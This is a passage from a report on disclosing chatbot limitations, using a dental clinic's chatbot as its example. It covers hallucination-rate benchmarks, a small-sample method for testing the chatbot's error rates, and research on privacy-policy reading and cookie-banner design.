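Some independent testers publish figures that are more current than any card. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A clinic could put the same notice, "AI can make mistakes", under a chatbot built on either model.

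Of the questions Astra fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to 59% instead of admitting that it does not know. This does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong.

Jackson and colleagues, who work at the firm, describe how the test runs. The questions come from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and engineering, and they are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model gets no documents and no search tool. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the rate is

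incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers. Per 100 questions, Gemini 4 Argon answered 48 correctly, and its 4% rate applies only to the other 52, so it gave about 2 wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a score equal to correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. Opus 5.5 scored 48, which together with the 50% rate implies about 65 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. Opus gave more correct answers than Argon, but also about eight times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters, and it matters a lot to a patient about to agree to a crown.

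The clinic cannot assume that these percentages apply to its chatbot, because its patients ask easier questions and the chatbot has the clinic's documents to work from. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their groupings of models hold for other scenarios or for questions of a different difficulty. At most, a model's tendency to abstain or guess might carry over. When the documents don't mention a plan, a model that tends to abstain may tell the patient to phone reception, while one that tends to guess may invent a percentage. The clinic can check whether its chatbot does either.

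The rates also change quickly. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm replaced questions that were too easy or already public and revised faulty ones, so rates from before and after the change are not strictly comparable, although GPT-6 Astra scored 50% on the new set. On the current version, which has 3,000 private questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the rate rose to 59% for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 points more of the questions correctly than Argon, but the rate rose from 4% to 11%. A newer model can know more and still be more likely to guess, so a clinic whose vendor upgrades the model should not assume that every kind of error has become rarer.

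### A hundred past questions

The clinic can avoid most of these problems by testing the chatbot it runs. It collects 100 questions that patients have asked, removes the names, and has the receptionist write down the right answers from the price list and the plan documents. She then asks the live chatbot each question in a new conversation and marks the reply. At two minutes a question, this takes about three hours and twenty minutes.

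She should draw the questions at random from the chat log or the inbox, because people remember the odd ones. She should keep the patients' own wording, including vague and misspelt questions, and include every language they write in, since one of the Finnish chatbots failed on a different symptom in each language. She should also decide on the categories before seeing the results, because anyone who sorts the errors afterwards can always find a category in which they cluster.

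Suppose 60 of the questions are about opening hours and bookings, and 40 are about prices and insurance. The chatbot answers all of the first 60 correctly but gets 6 of the other 40 wrong.

| Questions | Wrong answers | Rate in the test | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and bookings | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to about 5% |
| Prices and insurance | 6 of 40 | 15% | about 7% to 29% |
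| All questions | 6 of 100 | 6% | about 3% to 12.5% |

A test of 100 questions is a sample, and another 100 would have given a somewhat different count. The last column shows how far off the count could be. For the two lower rows it is the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample. With *p* as the share of wrong answers, *n* as the number of questions and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

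[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 6 wrong answers in 100, this gives 7.6% plus or minus 4.8 points, or 2.8% to 12.5%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a similar range here but fails when there are no errors. For 0 wrong answers in 60, it puts the true rate at exactly zero with no uncertainty, which 60 questions can't establish.

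A chatbot that gets 5% of booking questions wrong has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of answering 60 in a row correctly, so a true error rate much above 5% is hard to reconcile with 0 errors in 60. A rate of 2% is quite easy to reconcile with that result, because such a chatbot would answer all 60 correctly in about 30% of tests. As a rule of thumb, after *n* questions with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. (The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit, 6% for 60 questions.) To bring the limit down to 1%, the receptionist would need about 300 questions without an error. For opening hours, that is hardly worth the effort, since the worst outcome of a wrong answer is usually a wasted trip.

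The overall rate of 6% is the least useful figure in the table because it isn't the rate for any kind of question patients ask. It is too high for bookings and too low for insurance. It also depends on the mix of questions. If patients started booking through an app and 80 of every 100 questions to the chatbot were about prices and insurance, the overall rate would double to 12% even if the chatbot didn't change. This is the same problem as the face detector's, with kinds of question in place of groups of people.

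If the six errors had fallen at random among the 100 questions, the chance that all six would be among the 40 on prices and insurance would be about 0.3%. The clinic can therefore be fairly sure that the chatbot is worse at these questions, but much less sure how often it gets them wrong. If patients ask 50 such questions a month, the chatbot answers somewhere between about 4 and 15 of them incorrectly.

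Dividing the category further would make each error rate less certain because it would be based on fewer questions. If 20 of the 40 questions were about insurance and all six errors were among them, the error rate for insurance would be 30%, with a range of about 15% to 52%. A clinic that wants a separate error rate for each insurance plan has to ask more questions about each plan.

The receptionist should also note when the chatbot declines to answer. Suppose that of 40 questions on prices and insurance, it got 30 right and 6 wrong, and told the patient to phone for the other 4. By Artificial Analysis's formula, its guessing rate is 60%, because it gave wrong answers to 6 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, although only 15% of the chatbot's replies were wrong. The clinic could ask its vendor to make the chatbot refer questions like those ten to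 reception. If it had referred all ten, it would have been just as useful to the other 30 patients and would have misled nobody.

The test will miss some errors. It uses past questions, so it does not cover a plan that the clinic will accept only from next month. A single question in a new conversation is also easier than the fifth in a long one, in which the patient has mentioned two children with different cover. The system can answer the same question differently tomorrow, so it makes sense to ask the insurance questions twice. The six wrong answers are not equally bad, since one might be out by €5 on a cleaning and another by the price of a crown.

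### When to test again

The result applies to the chatbot only as it was on the day of the test. The clinic should repeat at least the 40 questions on prices and insurance whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt, or the clinic loads a new price list, accepts another insurer or adds a language. January is also a good time to repeat them, because insurance plans often change their terms at the start of a year. A patient's complaint about a wrong answer is another good reason.

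The clinic will usually know about its own changes but not the vendor's. Some developers publish the information the vendor would need to pass on, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index includes a change log and a stated version policy among its items. The clinic can ask for a contract clause requiring the vendor to announce model changes in advance. Without one, it could test every three months, but this would still miss some changes. The guessing rate of OpenAI's flagship model, for example, rose from 50% to 59% between late October and mid-November.

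Small tests are poor at detecting small changes. If the chatbot got 6 of 40 questions wrong before an update and gets 2 of 40 wrong after it, the new range for its error rate is about 1% to 17%, which still includes the old 15%. The clinic should not announce that the problem has gone. It should be even more careful if it sent the six failed questions to the vendor, because the vendor may have corrected only those six answers. About half of the questions in the repeat test should therefore be new.

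## Do people read and understand long privacy notices?

Suppose the clinic has finished its hundred questions and knows that the chatbot is unreliable on insurance. It still has to tell its patients. The easiest place to do so is the privacy policy, because the website already has one and adding a paragraph takes five minutes. Businesses have long used privacy policies and terms of service to make the disclosures the law requires. For about twenty years, researchers have measured how many customers find these texts, read them, understand them and act on them.

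### Who opens the page?

A privacy policy normally sits behind a small link at the bottom of a website. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, reports that people commonly complain about policies that take several clicks to reach. Some companies also split their policies across several documents. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) collected the documents that govern chats with the chatbots of six American AI developers. To find them all, they had to follow links from each main policy and open new accounts. OpenAI relied on at least six documents. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, which many users would presumably want to know.

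Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, measured how many online shoppers open software licence agreements, the contracts that govern how buyers may use a program. They used browsing records from January 2007 for 45,091 American households that had let a research company log every page they opened. They looked at visits to 66 companies that sold software or gave it away online, and separated likely buyers from people who had come for a manual or technical help. They counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for more than a second as a reader, and only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 did so. A later version of the study with 90 companies found the same rate, and the researchers add that most of those who opened a licence read only a small part of it.

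Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, perhaps because they trusted those sellers less. A nine-person clinic may therefore get slightly more readers than a hospital chain, but still only slightly more than one in 1,000. A more prominent link would probably not change this. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) used the same kind of records and found that sellers that displayed their licences more prominently gained hardly any readers. The few who did read were about as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided as when they were not.

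### What reading would cost

People have a good reason not to click. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long an American would need to read the policy of every website she visited, once a year:

hours per year = words per policy ÷ reading speed × number of sites ÷ 60

They counted the words in the policies of the 75 most popular websites, which ran from 144 words to 7,669. The median was 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high-school education, such a policy takes about 10 minutes. They estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year, which gives

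10 × 1,462 = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours.

That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. The estimate ranges from 181 to 304 hours, depending on the length of the policies and the number of sites. The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not match its own table. The number of sites is the least certain input, because the audience-measurement firm Nielsen had only weekly and monthly counts, and the researchers had to guess how many of each month's sites were new. Even if the true number were half as large, the reading would take 122 hours, about three working weeks.

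Skimming doesn't help much. McDonald and Cranor also asked 212 people to answer questions about a policy, starting with the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines. Finding the address typically took 6.3 minutes, which comes to 154 hours a year. Answering all five questions typically took between 18 and 26 minutes, longer than it would take to read most of the policies in full at 250 words a minute.

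For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) had 543 people sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken 29 to 32 minutes to read, but 74% of participants skipped it using a "quick join" button. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, enough to read about 300 of its roughly 8,000 words. Participants could not skip the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had inserted clauses in the terms saying that NameDrop would share data with the National Security Agency and employers, and that users would pay with their first-born child. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms.

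The people who refused had spent longer on the text, by 30 seconds for the privacy policy and 90 seconds for the terms. Perhaps reading put them off, or perhaps suspicious people both read more and refuse more. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not decide who would read.

People's own accounts are more encouraging. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* cites a survey in which nearly 75% of participants claimed that they would read privacy policies if the policies were better designed. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users of AI tools for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. Thirteen said they skimmed the companies' official documents, and two others had an AI summarise them. The participants were mostly daily users recruited for an hour's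 conversation about AI, so they were probably more interested than most people, but six still didn't know what they had agreed to.

People who do look at a policy tend to choose what to read by its headings. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) draws on eye-tracking research to argue that a heading such as "Your California Privacy Rights" leads everyone outside California to skip the section, even the parts that apply to them. If a clinic put its warning about insurance answers under "Automated processing", the patients it was written for would probably skip it.

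### What a readability score measures

Suppose a patient does reach the paragraph. Researchers and regulators often judge whether she could follow it by a readability score. The best known is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which dates from 1948:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Most texts score between 0 and 100 on the Flesch reading ease scale, and higher scores mean easier reading. A score of 60 to 70 is usually considered plain English, and one below 30 suitable for university graduates. New York and Florida require insurance policies to reach a minimum score, and Microsoft Word can calculate a text's score.

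The clinic might write: "Although we endeavour to keep this service accurate, patients should obtain confirmation from reception before relying on any information about their insurance that the chatbot provides." This sentence has 26 words and 51 syllables, or 1.96 syllables per word. Its Flesch reading-ease score is 206.835 − 26.39 − 165.95, or about 14.

It could give the same advice by writing, "The chatbot may be wrong about your insurance, so please phone reception to check." That sentence has 14 words and 20 syllables, or 1.43 syllables per word, so it scores 206.835 − 14.21 − 120.86, or about 72. The shorter words add 45 points and the shorter sentence adds 12.

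Privacy policies are long and hard to read. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), a study of policies from 1996 to 2021, found that those from 2018 averaged 3,200 words and scored 32.2 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where lower scores mean harder text. Almost all of these came from popular websites. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) covers about a million documents from a wider range of sites. Its median policy grew from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019, with the sharpest growth after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, came in. The median reading level rose from 11.9 to 13.2 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which gives an American school grade, so the typical policy went from the last years of high school to the first year of college.

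Recent work doesn't show privacy policies getting shorter or easier to read. *SoK* (August 2026) reports that average lengths range from 1,522 to 3,057 words across studies and have increased substantially over time. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), which examines AI providers' policies, cites recent long-term studies in which readability and vagueness remain problems.

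Small organisations do somewhat better. *Privacy Policies over Time* found that less popular websites had more readable policies, and an analysis cited in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* found that lower-ranked sites' policies averaged about 1,400 words, compared with more than 2,000 for higher-ranked ones. Reading 1,400 words still takes almost six minutes, which is long for someone who only wants to know about a dental crown.

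### Why a good score proves little

The clinic's plain sentence still scores 72 with its words in reverse order, beginning "Check to reception phone please", because the words and syllables are the same. "We may share some data with some partners" scores 93, but a reader doesn't learn which data or which partners. A notice that repeated one clear sentence two hundred times would score the same as the sentence alone, though few readers would finish it.

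Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, measured the clarity of privacy policies by the decisions people made about them. The team, which included economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, paid 300 people to each accept or reject the policies of 36 imaginary apps. Before every decision, participants saw a list of five practices to avoid, such as using the phone's location. Participants who rejected a policy had a 50% chance of winning $8. Accepting a policy raised that chance by 0, 5 or 50 percentage points if it included at most two of the five practices, and lowered it by the same amount if it included three or more.

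The policies came in four versions. Two listed each practice on a separate short line, and two combined two or three practices in each legalistic paragraph. One version in each format mentioned only the five relevant practices, and the other added ten irrelevant ones.

From the decisions, the researchers calculated a comprehensibility score. If *A*(*t*) is the share of correct decisions when *t* is at stake, the score is

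*C* = 4 × ∫ (*A*(*t*) − ½) d*t*, taken from *t* = 0 to *t* = 0.5.

Someone who answers by tossing a coin is right half the time and scores 0%, and someone who is always right scores 100%. A reader who is right 75% of the time, whatever the stakes, scores 4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 50%.

This score ranked all four versions, and the one with short lines and no extra items came first. The Flesch score rose with the short lines but did not reflect the ten irrelevant items, because it does not account for length. Yet those items reduced accuracy more than the legalistic wording did. A clinic that simplifies its sentences until its word processor shows a good readability score, then adds paragraphs on its data-protection officer, software vendor and commitment to innovation, may end up with a notice that people use less well than the original.

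### Do readers understand what they have read?

Even trained readers disagree about what privacy policies mean. Reidenberg and colleagues (2015) had privacy experts, graduate students and ordinary internet users interpret the same policies. The groups largely agreed about some practices, such as what data a company collected, but interpreted the passages on sharing data with others quite differently. Waldman (2018) quotes their conclusion that "ambiguous wording in typical privacy policies" undermines the policies as notice to the public. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of attempts to analyse policies by computer, notes that law and policy experts struggle to agree on their content. If experts can't agree on what a sentence means, a quiz on it has no correct answer, and customers can't work out the meaning by reading more carefully.

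Clearer wording does not necessarily change how people understand a privacy policy. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes an experiment by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler with a census-weighted sample of 1,441 Americans. Participants read extracts from privacy policies on Facebook's face recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails, in either older wording criticised as too vague or newer, explicit wording. There was evidence that they read closely, but the two groups came away with the same view. Many thought they had authorised practices they found highly intrusive, even when the text was too vague for a lawyer to think it authorised anything.

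Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers focus on the language, while lay people combine it with what they already believe about companies. This is a problem for the clinic, because patients who understand its notice may still act on it differently. A patient who thinks chatbots look up insurance plans as reliably as a calculator adds numbers may read "may be wrong about your insurance" as legal caution, while one who distrusts all AI may read it as confirming that distrust.

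A quiz can test understanding in a narrower sense, whether people can report what a text contains. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to different presentations of a privacy policy, some designed to slow them down or explain important terms, and then quizzed them on it. Even with the best format, which recapped the policy in slides, 41.7% of people reached the 80% pass mark on their first attempt. In three of the conditions, people who failed had to review the policy and retake the quiz, and 66.4% of them improved.

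When failing had no consequences, 97.3% of people who scored below the pass mark still consented. A business that counted clicks on "I agree" would have recorded almost everyone as informed.

### Can a simpler format help?

One proposed remedy is to make privacy notices comparable, as nutrition labels do for food. Kelley, Cranor and colleagues designed a standard table that shows which kinds of information a company collects and how it uses and shares them. After a laboratory study with 24 people, they tested the table online, with 789 participants according to IGERT's *Standardized format for privacy policies*, a summary from an American graduate research programme. They compared five formats: the table, a shorter table, a short standardised text, a full-length policy, and a layered policy, meaning a one-screen overview with a link to the full text. Participants found information more accurately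 and faster with the standardised formats, and they disliked the task less.

For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Omri Ben-Shahar and Chilton had a market research firm run a survey with intimate questions about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, each respondent saw one of six versions of a privacy notice or, in the control group, a blank screen. The six versions described the same policy but followed recommended practice, such as clear titles, concrete examples, active language and a readable font, to different degrees. Ben-Shahar, a law professor, had already co-written a book against mandatory disclosure and expected simplification to fail. Because his views were known, he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before they had the data.

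The privacy policy's format had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected their rights to be, or how much they were willing to reveal. The policy's terms were very unfavorable to participants. In the clearest version, the researchers stated that they would sell the answers and give them to insurance companies. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton reported at a conference, and the people who had seen a blank screen were satisfied too.

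These two results are compatible because the participants had different goals. Kelley, Cranor and colleagues asked people to find information in a policy, and a good table made that easier. Ben-Shahar and Chilton showed people a notice before a survey they had already decided to take. Those people weren't looking for anything in the notice and had no rival survey with a better policy to choose, and clear titles cannot help someone who scrolls past them. The treatments also differed, since a standard table is a bigger change than better headings and a better font. A label can therefore help people who are already looking for an answer without leading more people to look.

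The Bucher experiment supports this reading. Shorter, more focused text clearly improved the decisions of participants who had money at stake on each policy and had to scroll to the end before deciding. Most of the gain from raising the stakes came with the first step, from nothing to five percentage points on an $8 prize, so a modest reason to care may be enough. But participants also knew exactly which five practices mattered, which real customers rarely do, so the result is best taken as what simplification can achieve under good conditions.

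Irrelevant items made people reject good policies more often, and legalistic wording made them accept bad ones more often. Nobody has shown that the same holds for AI notices. If it does, a clinic that added side issues to its warning would lead patients to reject more correct answers from its AI, and one that used legal language would lead them to trust more wrong ones.

A notice can also change behaviour without informing anyone, just by raising a subject. In *Now that you mention it*, Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (2017) found that people in a survey revealed less about themselves after reading about privacy, even when what they read was favourable to the company. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents did not become more guarded, perhaps because they ignored the notice or because a survey on sexual behaviour had already made them think about privacy. But when people do become more cautious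 after a notice, an experimenter cannot conclude that they understood it, because it may only have reminded them that there was something to worry about.

### Labels in the app store

The largest trial of privacy labels has been on phones. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and it displays the declarations in a standard format in its App Store. A developer who builds in another company's advertising code may not know everything that code collects, just as the clinic may not know which model its chatbot runs on, so the label may show a guess as fact. *SoK* also cites six papers that found privacy labels vague, despite their standard categories.

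Kelley, Cranor and colleagues tested whether people use privacy labels when choosing an app. In role-playing studies, they asked participants to pick apps for a friend with a new Android phone, from pairs of similar apps that requested different permissions. Participants who saw a short list of "Privacy Facts" on the app's page were more likely to choose the app that requested fewer permissions. Brand names and user ratings weakened the effect.

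Popularity seems to matter in a similar way with AI tools. Of the 21 people Cao and colleagues interviewed, 14 chose a tool mainly because it was popular, and 10 of those 14 took its popularity as a sign that it protected their data better. Patients usually have no alternatives to compare with a clinic's chatbot, because they choose the dentist and get whichever chatbot she uses.

### What carries over to AI notices

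A clinic that puts its AI notice in the privacy policy, or behind a "Learn more about our AI" link, should expect about the same share of people to open it as open a software licence. At that rate, if 2,000 patients a year used the chatbot, two to four would see the notice, and fewer would finish it. Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023) reviewed 270 computer-science papers on privacy law and concluded that there was a strong case against relying on individuals to manage their own privacy. An AI notice that relies on patients to study a document and then protect their own interests has the same weakness.

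The patient also has little power to act on what she reads. She can't strike out a clause of the privacy policy or ask for a chatbot that knows her insurance plan. If the clinic has stopped answering the phone, she has to use the chatbot or go without help.

AI notices can be short, though. At 250 words a minute, "You are chatting with an AI" takes less than a second and a half to read. By McDonald and Cranor's method, reading it once on each of 1,462 websites would take 35 minutes a year, compared with 244 hours for the privacy policies. On the same basis, the 15-word limitation statement about insurance cover would take about an hour and a half. Nobody could reasonably refuse to read such notices for lack of time. Banner blindness is still a risk, as with cookie banners.

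The patient can also check an AI notice, which she can hardly ever do with a privacy policy. McDonald and Cranor borrow a distinction from the economics of advertising. Buyers can judge some qualities of a product before they buy it, such as its colour, and others only after using it. They cannot judge a third kind even then, such as the nutrients in food, and privacy is largely of this third kind. A patient whose clinic sells her data may never find out, however carefully she read the policy.

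She will find out about the crown when the bill comes, or sooner if she phones. Reading the notice is immediately useful to her, as it was to the people Bucher and colleagues paid but not to Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents. But someone who asks a health chatbot whether to ignore chest pain, as the Finnish researchers did in their test, may not be able to check the answer in time. Checking also takes effort, so a limitation statement helps the woman asking about the crown more than an error warning does, provided it is on the screen when she asks.

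## What do cookie banners show about short notices that ask for a click?

A cookie banner asks visitors to accept or reject cookies, the small files that a site stores in their browsers. Some cookies are necessary, for example to remember what is in a shopping basket, while others let advertisers follow people between sites. EU law requires consent for every cookie that is not strictly necessary, and since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has required that consent to be informed, specific and freely given. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) report in *(Un)informed Consent* that 62% of 6,579 popular European websites showed a banner after the regulation took effect, up from 46% in January 2018.

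Cookie banners are a useful test for AI notices because, unlike privacy policies, they usually take seconds to read and appear without anyone looking for them. Researchers can also observe what people do instead of relying on what they say they do, because websites can record clicks and show different versions to thousands of real visitors at random. If these short notices still don't lead to informed decisions, length and hidden links can't be the only reasons that privacy policies fail.

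### One shop and 82,890 visitors

Utz and colleagues ran three experiments on a German-language e-commerce website between November 2018 and March 2019. Each of the 82,890 visitors saw one version of a banner, and software recorded whether they clicked on it and what they chose. Most visitors came from a search engine to read about a product. In earlier figures for the site, about 85% of visitors left within ten seconds, so many would have ignored any banner.

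The experiment on position had 14,135 visitors. Of those who saw the banner in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% interacted with it, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom of the screen and 2.9% for a bar along the top. The researchers suggest that the corner banner got more clicks because it covered the text people had come to read. A click on a banner that blocks the page may only mean that someone wanted it out of the way. In a later experiment with mostly American online workers, position had no significant effect, according to the review by Birrell and colleagues.

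The experiment on choices had 36,530 visitors. Some banners had only an "Accept" button, and others had "Accept" and "Decline". The most detailed banners listed types of cookies, or the companies behind them, with a tick box for each. When the boxes were already ticked, around 30% of phone users and 10% of computer users accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did, and between 1% and 4% allowed at least one item.

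The last experiment, with 32,225 visitors, compared banners stating that the site "uses cookies" with banners stating that it "collects your data". Half of the banners also linked to the privacy policy. Slightly more people made a choice when the text mentioned cookies, and the link had no significant effect on how many did. Layout and ticked boxes had far more effect than the wording or the link.

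Utz and colleagues conclude that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively consent to third-party cookies, which are set by advertisers and other outside companies, if websites asked about each purpose separately and ticked nothing in advance. The rest would not necessarily object to such cookies, since accepting every purpose took several clicks and visitors who did nothing counted as not consenting. When the banner offered only "Accept" and "Decline", more people accepted than declined.

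The shop's visitors also seem to have been unusually reluctant to accept cookies. The researchers compared them with about 3 million records from 2,000 websites that used banners from a company called Cookiebot. When the boxes started empty, 5.6% of visitors to the Cookiebot sites accepted, compared with 0.16% of the shop's visitors who made a choice. When the boxes were already ticked, 98.8% of the Cookiebot sites' visitors accepted, compared with 83.6% of the shop's. The Cookiebot sites chose their own settings, so those that ticked the boxes may have differed in other ways too, but such differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 5.6% and 98.8%.

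### When rejecting takes an extra click

*Cookiescanner* (2023), a paper on software that detects cookie banners, notes that pre-ticked boxes are unlawful in the EU. Another common design leaves "Reject" off the first screen, so visitors have to open a settings menu to find it. The paper links a €150 million fine for Google to a design of this kind.

Many websites buy their banners from consent-management companies, much as the dental clinic buys its chatbot. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected the banners that leading suppliers had provided to popular British websites and found manipulative designs on most of them. Birrell and colleagues, whose review includes this study, report estimates that between 54% and 95% of cookie banners fail the GDPR's standard for free and informed consent. They also cite a finding that 38% of consent-management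 companies offered only designs that nudged users towards accepting. A website owner who wanted a neutral banner might therefore have had to change supplier.

Birrell and colleagues estimate that removing the reject button from a banner's first screen raises consent by 20 to 30 percentage points, the largest effect of any design choice they reviewed. They base this on an experiment by Nouwens and colleagues and a later experiment.

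In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied the same design on thousands of websites. The 563 American participants installed a browser extension that showed its own cookie banner in place of any the site already had. The extension passed each choice on to the website where it could, so the choices had real effects. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. On each new site, the extension picked one of six banner designs at random.

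The baseline design showed "Accept", "Reject" and "Settings" with equal prominence. On the assigned sites, people accepted everything in 65% of choices and rejected everything in 24%. Hiding the reject button behind "Settings" cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points, or about three-quarters. During ordinary browsing, it cut them by 9.4 points, or about two-thirds. The table shows the results for ordinary browsing, with the estimated effect of each design added to the baseline.

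| What people did | All buttons visible | "Reject" hidden | "Accept" hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all cookies | 61% | 66% | 18% |
| Rejected all cookies | 14% | 5% | 23% |
| Closed the banner | 22% | 24% | 52% |
| Accepted some cookies | 3% | 5% | 7% |

Hiding "Accept" had an even larger effect. Most people who would have accepted closed the banner instead of looking for the button or rejecting cookies. Purely visual changes had much smaller effects. Putting "Accept" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points during ordinary browsing, and also greying out the other buttons did not raise it further.

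Hiding the reject button raised consent by only 5 to 8 points in this experiment, well below the 20 to 30 points in the review. One likely reason is that some participants closed the banner or picked individual types of cookies instead. Acceptance was also already high, which left less room for it to rise. The participants were all American and see fewer banners than Europeans do. A later version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) adds a survey in which a European sample reported similar attitudes to privacy, though people with similar attitudes may still respond differently to banners.

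### What a click can prove

Websites treat a click on "Accept" as evidence that the visitor was informed and agreed. In the experiments, the extension chose the designs at random, so the people who saw a hidden reject button knew as much about cookies, on average, and wanted the same things as the people who saw a visible one. People learn nothing from a button's position about what a website does with their data, so the layout caused any difference in how the two groups clicked. On the assigned sites, at least three quarters of the people who would have rejected cookies did something else when rejecting took an extra click. A website owner cannot tell from a single "Accept" whether that person would have chosen differently if the buttons had been elsewhere, so the click is not evidence that the person was informed.

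Accepting cookies doesn't show that a person was uninformed. Someone who understands cookies may slightly prefer to reject them but not think it worth opening a menu, which took people about four extra seconds. In Farronato and colleagues' exit survey, participants could name sensible benefits and costs of sharing data, and fewer than 4% were unsure what cookies do.

Many participants, though, were wrong about what closing a banner with the "X" does. When asked, 52.2% believed that it rejects cookies and 21.7% that it accepts them, while the rest were unsure. American websites normally collect data unless someone objects, so over half of the participants may have thought they were refusing collection when they were allowing it. The mistake matters because closing the banner was the second most common choice during ordinary browsing.

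The German shop's visitors were also unsure what their clicks did. Of the 94 who told Utz and colleagues what they expected after clicking "Decline", 28 thought the site would shut them out, and 12 thought it would continue as if they had accepted. The 12 had some reason to be suspicious. Birrell and colleagues cite several studies in which websites set cookies even after visitors refused them.

The experiments do suggest that people have preferences about cookies. Farronato and colleagues found that differences between people explained far more of the variation in acceptance than differences between websites. From their model, they estimated that about 45% of participants were inclined to accept, 18% strongly disliked sharing data, and 37% were more selective. Participants accepted cookies less often on adult, political and government sites, and more often on sites they normally visited.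 Some rejected cookies even when they had to look for the button. In the German experiment, people rejected cookies about as often on the long lists as on the simple banners, although this could take five or six more clicks.

Many people thus have a real but weak preference that a small obstacle is enough to override. With the baseline banner alone, 30.8% of participants made different choices on different sites, compared with 68.9% across all six designs. Part of that rise may come from counting more banners per person, but it is also consistent with weak preferences.

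### Plain words and missing facts

Most cookie banners are not full of difficult words, so simplifying the wording may do little for people who spend only seconds on them. For *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?* (2021), Santos, Rossi and colleagues had lawyers, linguists and computer scientists read 407 banners from popular English-language websites. Only 9% used technical jargon to describe what the cookies were for. But 20% gave no purpose, and 89% broke at least one legal requirement, by the researchers' reading of the law. Among the banners that gave a purpose, the most common was some version of improving the "user experience", which appeared in 61%. That phrase is easy to read, but it doesn't tell visitors whether an advertiser will get their browsing history.

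*Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, September 2026) tested plain-language versions of cookie banners. The researchers took the banners of 200 websites and extracted the text from 181. OpenAI's o3 model matched each banner to a standard list of 11 purposes that the online advertising industry uses. The researchers then replaced the original text with plain-language descriptions of those purposes, which they had written with the help of rewriting software. On one common readability formula, this typically lowered a banner's reading level from college graduate to seventh grade (about age 12 or 13).

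They computed these scores with software and tested no readers. They list better "user understanding" among their results, but they also write that a user study should follow. Readability scores cannot replace a user study, as the privacy-policy research showed. For example, one original banner in this study got a perfect score for comprehensibility. It said that the site used cookies, that anyone who continued browsing agreed to them, and that there was a privacy policy. It gave no reason for using cookies, and rewording the banner could not have added one.

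The AI model sometimes had to guess what a vague banner meant. For instance, it usually took a mention of personalised advertising to mean that the website built profiles of its visitors, even if the banner didn't say so. A rewritten banner could therefore clearly state something the website had not disclosed and might not do.

The new texts are also long. The researchers manually matched Microsoft's banner to four of the purposes, and the plain-language descriptions of these total about 285 words. Reading them would take more than a minute at 250 words a minute. In the German experiment, people who submitted a choice typically did so within four to eight seconds.

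Plain language would do little for the dental clinic's error warning either, because "AI can make mistakes" is already plain.

### Do people get used to banners?

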